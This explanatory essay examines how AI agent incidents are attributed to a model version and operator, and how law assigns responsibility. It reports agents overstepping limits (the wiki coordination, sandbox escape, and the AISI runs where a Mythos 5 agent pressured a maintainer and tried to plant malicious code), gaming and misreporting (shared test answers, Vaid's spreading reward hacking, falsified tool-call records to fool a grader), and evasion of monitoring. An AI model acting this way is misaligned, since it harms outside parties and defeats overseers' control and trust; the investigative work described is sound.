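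OpenAI agents made 18,000 posts on a public wiki over six weeks, under 3,700 names they chose themselves, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). Other reports give between 15,000 and 17,000 posts or edits, and some put the activity at two months. The agents shared answers to test questions and discussed ways around the restrictions on their internet access. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), and published their findings on 4 September.

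The researchers could easily tell that the posts belonged together. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, so there was almost no human activity to separate from the agents' activity. On Wikipedia, the same posts would have been mixed with a huge number of unrelated edits. Finding out whose agents they were was harder, and the researchers had to combine several clues.

| Clue | Developer | Operator | Version |
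|---|---|---|---|
| About half of the names mention OpenAI | Moderate | Weak | None |
| 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud | Weak | Weak | None |
| Thousands of agents were answering questions from the same timed test | None | Moderate | None |
| Posting stopped after visits linked to OpenAI | Moderate | Fairly strong | None |
| OpenAI acknowledged the agents | Conclusive | Conclusive | None |

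Fortune (2026) reports the share of the agents' names that mention OpenAI. The roughly 1,850 names are not independent evidence, because the agents could read one another's posts and copy a naming style. Models that misidentify themselves also tend to name a famous developer such as OpenAI. A name would be better evidence if the agent had taken it from its surroundings, such as a file path on the machine it was using, but a reader can't tell this from the name alone. Even if the names were right about the developer, an OpenAI customer could have been running the agents.

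ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that nearly all the edits came through Azure, which fits a single large operation. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* describes Azure as infrastructure that OpenAI sometimes uses, but Microsoft also rents it to many other companies. If OpenAI's agents would use Azure 90% of the time and other operators' agents 20% of the time, the use of Azure multiplies the odds that the agents were OpenAI's by 4.5. This factor applies once, not to each of the nearly 17,000 edits, because a single operator normally runs all its agents in the same place.

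The posts suggested an evaluation or a training exercise, but its purpose was unclear to outsiders. Ars Technica thought it was probably an internal test of hacking ability, whereas *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes a benchmark for web research. Reuters later quoted questions on subjects such as the prevalence of cancer in Iowa, which fit Willison's description better. An AI developer is the most likely organisation to run thousands of agents on such a test, but a large customer or a well-funded academic group could also do so.

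The main alternative to OpenAI running the agents itself was that a customer ran them using OpenAI's models. That would explain the names and also the Azure addresses, because Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models for its own customers. It fits less well with Fortune's report that the agents stopped posting after someone visited the wiki from a source linked to OpenAI, which suggests that OpenAI knew about an obscure site and was able to stop the agents. But OpenAI could also have noticed a customer's misuse, looked at the site and suspended the account, so the visits are evidence that OpenAI ran the agents but not proof.

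Ars Technica reports that the researchers treated OpenAI's involvement as an educated guess. They had the agents' posts but not their reasoning, which was in OpenAI's records. TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson at first would not say whether the agents were the company's own, and pointed out that it had not seen the findings before publication. Yet a spokesperson also told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face, which OpenAI could hardly have known if the agents were another operator's. OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own. On 5 September it acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed what it now called the "wiki incident", and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

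OpenAI's acknowledgement is stronger evidence than all the earlier clues combined, because OpenAI had the records and no obvious reason to accept responsibility for someone else's agents. The acknowledgement settled who had developed the models and who was operating them, but the public evidence doesn't identify a version. There may not have been a single version. Willison describes the models as still in training, and if their weights changed during those weeks, posts from the beginning and the end of the period came from different checkpoints. Only someone with OpenAI's logs could match a post to a checkpoint.

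### From one site to many

The report on the wiki gave other people something to search for. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding other sites that agents had used. By 9 September, Fortune (2026) had reported twelve more. The researchers believed these agents were not the group that had attacked Hugging Face.

According to Reuters, many of the investigators connected the new sites to the wiki by looking for strings of data that appeared on both at around the same time. Others matched usernames or looked for agents trying to answer the same obscure questions. In some cases, they traced the activity to Azure addresses. These clues differ greatly in strength. Two unrelated agents are very unlikely to produce the same long random string, but they can easily choose similar usernames, and two companies can give their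 agents the same benchmark question. Reuters could not verify every site, and the investigators' totals differed, though everyone it spoke to counted more than ten.

These methods identify a model only indirectly, by connecting a new site to an old one and applying the old site's attribution to the new one. Errors can accumulate when sites are connected in a chain. If site B resembles the wiki, site C resembles B and site D resembles C, and each connection independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only 73%. Comparing every new site directly with the wiki avoids this.

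The security company Zenity found about 1,000 further messages on four other web services. Zenity Labs' *URL Laundering by Rogue Agents* attributes most of them to the group from the wiki. Most of the messages shared destinations and identifiers with the wiki data, and the agents had used some of the same outside services. They had also labelled their messages similarly, often with a word followed by a number. No label appeared in both sets, but Zenity had expected this because each label usually belonged to a single message rather than to an agent.

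The matching destinations are weaker evidence than they seem because Zenity found the messages by searching for links to addresses it knew or suspected the wiki agents had used. Many of the results were therefore bound to contain those addresses. The search might also have found another developer's agents if they had been sent to the same public database for the same benchmark. The shared identifiers and the combination of outside services are better evidence, to the extent that Zenity didn't select for them.

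About a third of the remaining messages use the same method on subjects that the wiki report doesn't mention, including the history of a private school in Srinagar and the result of a South African cycle race. Zenity thinks these come from other rounds of a similar task but calls this unconfirmed. A few dozen others contain only a technical test, with nothing that could be used to attribute them. Even if Zenity is right about the group, its evidence traces the messages only to OpenAI's agents, not to a particular model.

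The Wikimedia Foundation, which operates Wikipedia, had more evidence about its own case because it could examine its own servers. On 5 October, it reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, stresses that Wikimedia had to discover and report this itself. Server records can show how much activity there was and where it came from, but they do not normally identify the model.

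### Named models and unknown ones

Transluce, a nonprofit research organisation, publishes its own and volunteers' investigations of agents on the public internet. The entries in its *Incident Investigations* vary widely in how specifically they identify the model. One volunteer report from 14 October names MiniMax M3 and M2.7, GLM 5 and 5.2, and Grok 4.5. Agents running on these models had tried to register with the US Environmental Protection Agency and to get past checks meant to keep out bots, though the volunteers did not establish that any of them got past the checks. Two other reports give "Model and operator unknown". One, also from 14 October, describes agents searching five archives of historical newspapers. The other, from 4 October, describes agents that used public web services to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner.

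The difference probably comes from whether the volunteers had a labelled run for comparison, and has little to do with how distinctive the agents' behaviour was. The first report concerns public benchmark runs, and people who publish such runs normally state which model they tested. The volunteers could therefore connect an attempted registration with a labelled run. METR had the same kind of evidence from OpenAI, but the volunteers' label was public. For the newspaper searches, the volunteers had the activity but no labelled run to connect it to.

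The Garner case shows why recognising an agent's task isn't enough to identify its model. The agents were working on a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult questions. Many companies and researchers test their models on it, so the question hardly narrows down the operator and doesn't narrow down the model at all. One of the two workflows had spread its code over 42 separate web links. This pattern might help identify the model if someone found it in a run with a known model and other models rarely produced it.

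Outsiders can sometimes learn which model was used because an operator makes a mistake. Pasquini and colleagues mention a campaign in which Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, identified the model as DeepSeek and the scaffold as Hermes Agent. The attacker had accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files, so Unit 42 could read the names there instead of inferring them from the attacker's behaviour.

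Searching the whole web also increases the risk of coincidental matches. Yan and colleagues cite a count of more than 6.6 billion requests from AI agents in a single month of 2026. If a pattern occurs by chance in one request in a million, a search through that month's traffic would find about 6,600 examples. Volunteers who look for agents behaving like those on the wiki will therefore find some, whether or not the same model produced them. "Unknown" is often the right answer, and a report that gives it can still be useful later. Someone can complete the attribution if a developer publishes its logs or another investigator finds a labelled run with the same strings.

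### Imitation and false accusation

Some traces are easy to fake. Anyone can instruct an agent to put "OpenAI" in its username, rent a server from Azure and post on a wiki. The wiki agents discussed impersonating the site's moderators. Forging a style of writing or working is harder but possible. GhostPrint, cited in Wang and colleagues' paper on coding agents, showed that a provider can tune a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint.

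Until the evidence was published on 4 September, hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have known what names the wiki agents used or how they wrote their messages. Anyone can now copy them, so a match in a new post is weaker evidence than a match in an old one. Independent records of when a post appeared are therefore valuable. Search services had indexed Zenity's messages between 10 May and 20 July, before the report came out, so a forger could not have learned the style from the report. Another agent could still have copied it from the wiki at the time.

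Fingerprints can also lead to the wrong developer without any forgery, for example if a classifier mistakes a small company's unreleased model for a better-known one. A volunteer who checks traces by hand and expects to find OpenAI's agents may make the same mistake. After the first report, investigators had good reason to consider OpenAI first, but each site they attributed to it on weak evidence would make the next weak attribution seem more plausible.

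Investigators can reduce this risk by testing the rival explanations before publishing. They can look for the same strings in material from before the incident, run several models on the same task to see whether others leave similar traces, and send the developer timestamps and addresses to compare with its logs. They can also make the attribution only as specific as the evidence supports, for example by naming "agents operated by OpenAI" instead of a particular GPT model.

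Asking the developer is unreliable because a guilty developer can deny everything. An innocent one may also struggle to clear itself, because the run took place elsewhere and it has no transcript to show. It can only show that its logs contain no such activity, which will persuade only people who trust that the logs are complete.

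## Does naming the model explain why the incident happened?

In the online shop example, the inference log shows that version `small-2` sent the delete command in the run `worker-7`. But two other models contributed. The planner had told the worker to clear old copies, and suppose it didn't specify which tables were old. Developer B's model reviewed the command and let it pass. If either of these models had acted differently, the customer database would probably have survived.

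### Finding the decisive step

Researchers call the search for the step that ruined a run failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed a definition that later work has largely adopted. Take a failed run τ and replace one action, by agent i at step t, with a correct one. The steps before t stay the same, and the later ones adapt to the change. If the task now succeeds, the original action was a decisive error:

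Δ(i,t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0

Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and τ^(i,t) is the run with the corrected action. A run can contain several decisive errors, so Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest. In the shop's case, the earliest would be the planner's instruction.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule. If a later agent is supposed to catch an error, the paper places the failure at the point where that agent misses it, because the run can still recover until then.

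| Rule | Step | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Last action | Delete command | A's `small-2` |
| Earliest decisive error | Unclear instruction | A's larger model |
| Missed chance to recover | Approval of the command | B's model |

All three answers fit the same log. Choosing between them partly means deciding what each agent was supposed to do, and investigators can't determine that from the log if nobody had defined the reviewer's duties.

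Even with a fixed rule, finding the step responsible for a failure is hard. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling them and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They judged what a correct action would have led to, without rerunning the systems. When GPT-4o read the logs, the best method for finding the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of cases. A different method was best at finding the step, but it was right in only 14.2% of cases, slightly better than the roughly 11.6% expected from guessing.

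Models from 2026 do considerably better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent commercial models on part of Who&When. On the longer logs, which average 29 steps, Claude Opus 5 found the right agent in 82% of cases, and Opus 4.8 found the right step in 39%. On logs averaging nine steps, the best results were 67% for the agent and 52% for the step. The percentages imply only 28 long logs, so each one changes the score by 3.6 points.

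*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces how an error spreads from step to step, because the step where a failure becomes visible may only have inherited it. Its step scores were 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points higher than the best earlier scores in its comparison. Its last check still relies on a model's judgement of whether repairing a step would have saved the run. *ReCast* (2026) instead defines a decisive error by rerunning the system from the corrected step.

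More complete logs help more than better analysis of existing ones. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the Who&When cases can't be settled reliably because the logs contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs. On their own collection of 220 failures, adding the inputs and a description of the system raised accuracy from 54% to 66% for identifying the responsible agent and from 17% to 30% for identifying the responsible step. Rerunning the system from the suspected steps raised step accuracy to 33%. An investigator can use such a tool to decide where to look first, but not to establish the cause.

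Identifying the agent that made the decisive error may also not show whether the model version mattered. In the automatically generated Who&When systems, every agent ran on the same version of GPT-4o, so the agent at fault differed from the others in its role and prompt but not in its weights. To find out whether the version mattered, the investigator has to rerun the system with a different one.

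### Replaying the task with another version

A replay test is an experiment on the version:

1. The investigator restores the task, data, scaffold and system prompt as they were on the night of the incident.
2. They run the task many times with the version that caused the damage and count the bad runs.
3. They change only the version and repeat the task equally often.
4. They calculate how likely the difference would be if the version had no effect.

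Suppose `small-2` deletes the customer table in 12 of 20 runs and the older `small-1` does so in 2 of 20. If the version made no difference, the 14 bad runs would be scattered at random among the 40, and the probability that exactly k of them fell to `small-2` would be

P(k) = C(20,k) · C(20,14−k) / C(40,14)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For k = 12, 13 and 14 together, this comes to 0.0011. Fisher's exact test also counts results that are equally extreme in the other direction, which gives a two-sided p of about 0.002. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, and the contractor can conclude that the version made a difference.

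Repeated runs are essential because a single rerun of `small-2` would leave the table intact 40% of the time, and the contractor might then wrongly clear the model. Even three bad runs out of five, compared with none out of five, would be weak evidence of a difference (p is about 0.17).

The result holds for the prompt the contractor used. Suppose the contractor repeats the test with a prompt that forbids all deletions, and neither version deletes the table in 20 runs. Going back to `small-1` would then have prevented most of the deletions, and changing the prompt would have prevented practically all of them. Both the version and the prompt are causes, and we can't sensibly divide the blame into shares that add up to 100%.

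Anthropic ran tests of this kind after four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. It cut three of the transcripts just before a harmful action and had nine models produce the next turn. The table shows how often four of those models did not go ahead with the harmful action in two of the transcripts.

| Model producing the next turn | Mythos 5's transcript | Internal research model's transcript |
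|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 38% |
| Opus 4.8 | About 80% | 22–27% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | About 85% | About 75% |

Opus 5 always held back when given Mythos 5's transcript, but almost never did in the other situation. A company that tested it only on that transcript would have concluded that switching to Opus 5 solved the problem. Anthropic also warns that the replayed model was continuing another model's actions, and for only one turn.

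It therefore built a simulated version of the exercise in which each model started afresh. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates don't transfer directly to real incidents, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour and any model that concluded it was in a simulation was correct. The large gap between Mythos 5 and its successors is more informative than any of the three percentages, but it also depends on how the auditor behaved.

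Some conditions can't be restored. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were reacting to one another on a message board. According to Redwood Research, the board began with one agent's request for help on an impossible task. An investigator could give a new agent a copy of the board, but the other agents would no longer reply to the new agent. Live websites also change, and their owners may have fixed the weakness the agent exploited or removed what it left behind. When Anthropic's replays ran for several turns, a Claude model had to make up the tool results.

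The version itself can also become unavailable. Providers retire old models, and OpenAI has restricted access to HPIM. Testing the closest available version instead would show only how that version behaves.

### An incident with labelled runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, already knew which models were responsible for its own incident because it had started the runs itself. In late July 2026, it was comparing two simulated networks that agents had to break into. AISI's *Incident Report* records 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July.

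In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. It stopped the runs within about an hour of noticing unusual data transfers.

News reports attributed 17 actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI also published how often it ran each of these two models, and subtraction gives the remaining figures.

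| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Without the number of runs, the counts of 17 and two would not show which model was more prone to such actions. If AISI had run Mythos 5 102 times and Sol 12 times, both would have averaged one action every six runs. The two models had similar numbers of runs, so the raw counts correctly indicate that Mythos 5 was more prone to them.

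Runs are a better unit of comparison than actions, because most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. Fisher's test comparing 9 of 43 runs with 1 of 35 gives a p of about 0.02. But the test assumes that the runs were independent, and they weren't, because later agents found and used accounts, materials and instructions that one agent had left in public.

According to OpenAI (2026), one of Sol's two actions used an access token that another lab's agent had left public. That agent was almost certainly running on Mythos 5. The run is correctly labeled with Sol's name, but Sol could not have taken this action in the same way if AISI had tested it alone.

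The other five models had no incidents, which is weak evidence in their favour. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model with Mythos 5's incident rate would have no incidents in nine independent runs about one time in eight.

The rates also come from an unusual configuration. AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access, and OpenAI adds that nobody had told the agents how they could use that access. In a number of runs, AISI had also misconfigured the prompt so that the agent believed it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. The faulty prompts don't explain every case, since some agents went out of scope even with the information they needed. But if more of these prompts went to Mythos 5 than to Sol, they would explain part of the difference between the two models' rates.

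### The same weights, alone and in a team

One model version can behave very differently depending on what it sees other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit the tests and allowed agents to stop and report the problem. Most experiments used the same version of GPT-5.6 Luna with the same settings.

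When Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything in the record to copy. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not receive the sentence.

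When the record contained a colleague's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Adding a one-line note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record still cheated.

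Cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread also depended on the task.

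If an investigator compared a Luna agent that cheated with one that didn't, both inference logs would show the same model version. The useful difference would be in the assembled prompts, if the operator had kept them, because the prompts would show what each agent had seen of its colleagues' work.

The definition of a decisive error also fits such teams poorly. In one experiment, Luna cheated in 44% of cases with no accepted cheat in the record, 96% with one, and 100% with three. With three in the record, correcting any one of them would probably have changed the rate very little, so none would count as decisive, even though together they more than doubled it.

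The model version still mattered in Vaid's results. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, but only from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not be true of Anthropic's models in general, since Vaid tested only one of them and cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

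### Version, configuration or system?

There is good reason to blame a model version when different models behaved differently under the same conditions, as Opus 5.5 and Luna did. Anthropic has even more direct evidence that training matters. It tested eight production models in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, and none of them carried out the attack. A variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage cheating carried it out in 38% of runs.

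Naming the version identifies which model has the tendency but doesn't explain why. Anthropic suspects that cheating learned in training explains much of the difference between its models, but has not confirmed this. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that similar behaviour in several companies' models suggests a stubborn problem rather than a quirk of one company's training. If he is right, switching to a competitor's model may reduce the risk without removing the cause.

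Others put more weight on the configuration. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind such incidents. Willison (2026) was not at all surprised by the AISI agents' behaviour, since they had open internet access and no cyber classifiers.

Anthropic's replays support this view up to a point. Without a reminder of which systems were in scope, Mythos 5 never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The weights were the same each time, so the operator's instructions mattered. But the model often returned to attacking outsiders within three turns of being told not to, and better instructions only partly make up for that fault.

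The configuration may have mattered more than the version in the Hugging Face attack. HPIM and Sol agents differed roughly twofold in joining the attack, while ChatGPT's software and system prompt could bring a more than hundredfold reduction in OpenAI's later tests, although the two figures measure different things.

A third view is that the fault lies in the system as a whole. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that the incidents of that summer had different technical causes and sees missing monitoring as the common failure. Vaid's experiments give this view some support for teams of agents, since one false acceptance by an automated check was enough to spread cheating among agents whose weights never changed. But the cheating did not spread to Opus 5.5, so the system was not the whole explanation there either. Blaming the system is also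 convenient for a developer whose model behaved worse than others in the same system.

These views conflict less than they seem, because they concern different comparisons. AISI gave all seven models internet access and switched off their developers' classifiers, so these two choices can't explain why Mythos 5 went out of scope more often than Sol. They can help explain why models went out of scope in AISI's tests but not, as far as anyone knows, when used by ordinary customers. Neither the model version nor the settings can explain why one Luna agent cheated when another with identical weights and instructions did not.

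Going back to `small-1` would not be enough for the shop's contractor to prevent another deletion, because it would still leave two bad runs in twenty. Correcting the prompt stopped the deletions with both versions, but only for this task, and the contractor's other prompts may have the same gap. It would make sense to correct the prompt first, then replay the other tasks on both versions before deciding whether to keep `small-2`.

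## Who is held responsible when the version is unknown or wrong?

Correcting the prompt may prevent the next deletion, but the online shop has still lost its customer database and will want compensation. It will turn first to its contractor. The contractor may try to pass the claim on to developer A, whose model sent the delete command. The contractor's chances of success depend partly on which version of the model sent it.

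### Who decided what

Up to four parties may have to answer for an agent's action. The developer trains the weights and decides when an alias moves to a new version. The operator chooses the model, writes the system prompt and grants permissions. The scaffold maker, often a separate company, writes the software that picks substitute models and checks permissions. The user sets the task. In the shop's case, facts about the version and configuration could count for or against each of them.

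| Party | Would count against it | Would help it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A knew before the release that `small-2` deletes more readily than `small-1` | The contractor had switched off A's safety filters |
| Operator | The prompt allowed deletions, and nobody tested new versions | A moved the alias that evening without notice |
| Scaffold maker | The software skipped a permission check | The contractor had disabled the check |
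| User | The task was to delete everything old | The tool's description hid that deletions were permanent |

A missing version hurts the contractor more than the shop. The shop can probably hold the contractor to its contract without knowing the version, since the contractor wrote the prompt. But the contractor needs the version to recover anything from A. Its replay test is evidence against `small-2`, but if the log records only `small-latest`, A can reply that the older version may have sent the command. The loss then tends to stay with whoever dealt directly with the victim. A log that wrongly names `small-1` would be worse for the contractor, because A could use it as evidence.

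Sometimes one company fills several of these roles. OpenAI had developed the models that attacked Hugging Face, operated the agents and set their task, so no finding about the version could shift those roles to another company. In AISI's tests, the roles were divided. Anthropic and OpenAI had trained the models that went out of scope, and AISI had chosen the settings, so knowing which model acted helps determine who has to explain what.

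### What the law requires

Three laws set duties to report AI incidents, and none of them requires the report to name the exact version.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of a high-risk system | Developer of a frontier model | Developer of a frontier model |
| Deadline | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest cases | 15 days, 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
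| Exact version required | No | No | No |
| Unreleased models in internal use | Probably not covered | Covered | Covered |
| In force in December 2026 | On paper | Yes | From 1 January 2027 |

The EU's AI Act calls whoever puts an AI system on the market under their own name the "provider", and calls the operator the "deployer". Its logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or critical infrastructure, so they would probably not cover an agent that maintains a shop's servers. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must automatically record events that help people notice risks and substantial modifications. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. None of the three articles lists the model version as something to record, although a log that doesn't reveal a change of model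 would do little to help people notice modifications.

When one company rents a model from another, the provider is the company that sells the finished system, which often isn't the model's developer. The six-month rule may therefore not cover the developer's own record of which weights served a call. Article 25 partly fills this gap by requiring the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information the suppliers will hand over. Makers of free, open-source tools are exempt, which would include the makers of a scaffold like OpenClaw.

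None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. If replacing the model counts as a significant change, an investigator may need a system's version history to find out whether the law applies to it.

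Article 73, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, probably won't bind anyone until December 2027, because the Omnibus postponed the rules that define those systems. It didn't postpone the article itself, and AI Investigations, a public guide for people who investigate AI incidents, lists the article's deadlines and a starting date of 2 August 2026. Once the article binds providers, they will have to report an incident as soon as they have established a link between it and their system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Until a provider has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. A provider that replaced the model immediately after an incident could break this rule.

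The Act generally does not cover testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, so HPIM, the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, would probably have fallen outside Article 73 anyway. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. According to AI Investigations, those that have signed the EU's code of practice for such models must include the chain of events and a root cause analysis in their reports. It is less clear whether the duty to report covers a model never meant for the market.

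The Omnibus also lets the EU's AI Office order a company under its supervision to explain its AI systems and to retain all the data and documents needed to check compliance. The Office mainly supervises systems whose maker, or a company in the same group, also developed the model. Such an order could matter more for attribution than the general rules on logs, because it could save inference logs that the company would otherwise delete, provided that the Office learns of the incident in time.

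California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (those trained with the most computing power) to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face attack because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running.

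This summary is too narrow. New York's law, set out in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and only three require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California's law also contains this kind, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that New York's law largely copies California's definitions. The exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit that deception. Some of the agents in OpenAI's test had falsified records of tool calls to see whether they could fool a grader. OpenAI could reasonably argue that these small trials showed no greater risk of catastrophe, but it would have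 more trouble relying on the exclusion, because it had designed the test to elicit hacking.

A report under either state's law has four parts: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model. A developer could fill in all four without naming the model. New York allows a developer to amend its report if it later learns more but doesn't require it to, so a good-faith mistake about the version could remain on file. New York's new AI office can add requirements by regulation, and the law specifically mentions information gathered after an incident. The office could use this power to ask for an identifier of the weights.

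Both laws cover unreleased models because they define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so a model used only in a Californian laboratory could fall outside it.

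*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's 15 days. The 72 hours begin only when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough information to reasonably believe one has. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. If the attack had been reportable under New York's rules, the deadline would have been 23 July. A developer that is slow to recognise its own agents therefore gets more time to report, although it can't ignore evidence already in its possession.

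New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Victims cannot sue under the law, but they keep their rights under other laws. Large developers also keep the right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible. That argument is easier to make when nobody has recorded the version and configuration.

### What the inquiries have asked for

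Officials began asking about the Hugging Face attack while it was still uncertain how many models were involved. KQED cites a Bloomberg report that there were three, but OpenAI's first announcement named GPT-5.6 Sol and described only one other model.

The first priority was to preserve the evidence. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, asking it to keep all materials on the attack, the "pre-release model" and the staff involved. They warned that courts could impose sanctions if the company let evidence be lost. If OpenAI had kept its internal logs for only 30 days, the records of the runs restarted on 7 July would have started to disappear on 6 August, three days after the letter.

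Later in August, Alabama went further with a subpoena, which a company can't simply decline to answer. The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) demands all documents on the model testing, the names of everyone involved in it, and every account and credential used in the intrusion. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must say who destroyed it, when and why. One request covers all materials on the "pre-release AI model" described in OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had several checkpoints of its internal research models, so the two sides could disagree about which ones this phrase includes. Even then, the demand for all documents on the testing should cover transcripts and inference logs, whatever the model was called.

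Members of Congress asked the most exact questions about the version. In a letter of 10 August published by Rep. Casar's office (2026), 29 House members asked OpenAI to identify each model "by name and version" and state what each one did. They noted that the public couldn't tell whether OpenAI was describing two models or two versions of one. They also asked whether the company was using the same versions internally for other purposes, whether the models had the same safety training as its public models, and whether its forthcoming models belonged to the same family. They asked OpenAI to publish the logs.

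OpenAI replied on 31 August, largely by pointing to reports and presentations that were already public. In a second letter, Rep. Casar's office (2026) objected that the company had not released the logs, the task prompt or the scoring incentives. Casar's list of unanswered questions, which isn't meant to be complete, doesn't include the one about versions. The reports by OpenAI and METR only partly answer that question, because they name the models but don't identify the weights.

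Senator Richard Blumenthal was more interested in whether outsiders could check the answers. In a letter of 9 September, he asked whether METR and Redwood Research had received unrestricted access to the "orchestration and prompt logs" for the whole period (Sen. Blumenthal's office, 2026). Orchestration logs record how the software started and directed the agents, so METR might have been able to use them to check the model names OpenAI had put on the transcripts. He also asked how changes to the design of GPT-6 Astra would affect records of what agents do and why. If a model does more of its reasoning internally and less in writing, its logs can still identify the version but contain less evidence of why it acted.

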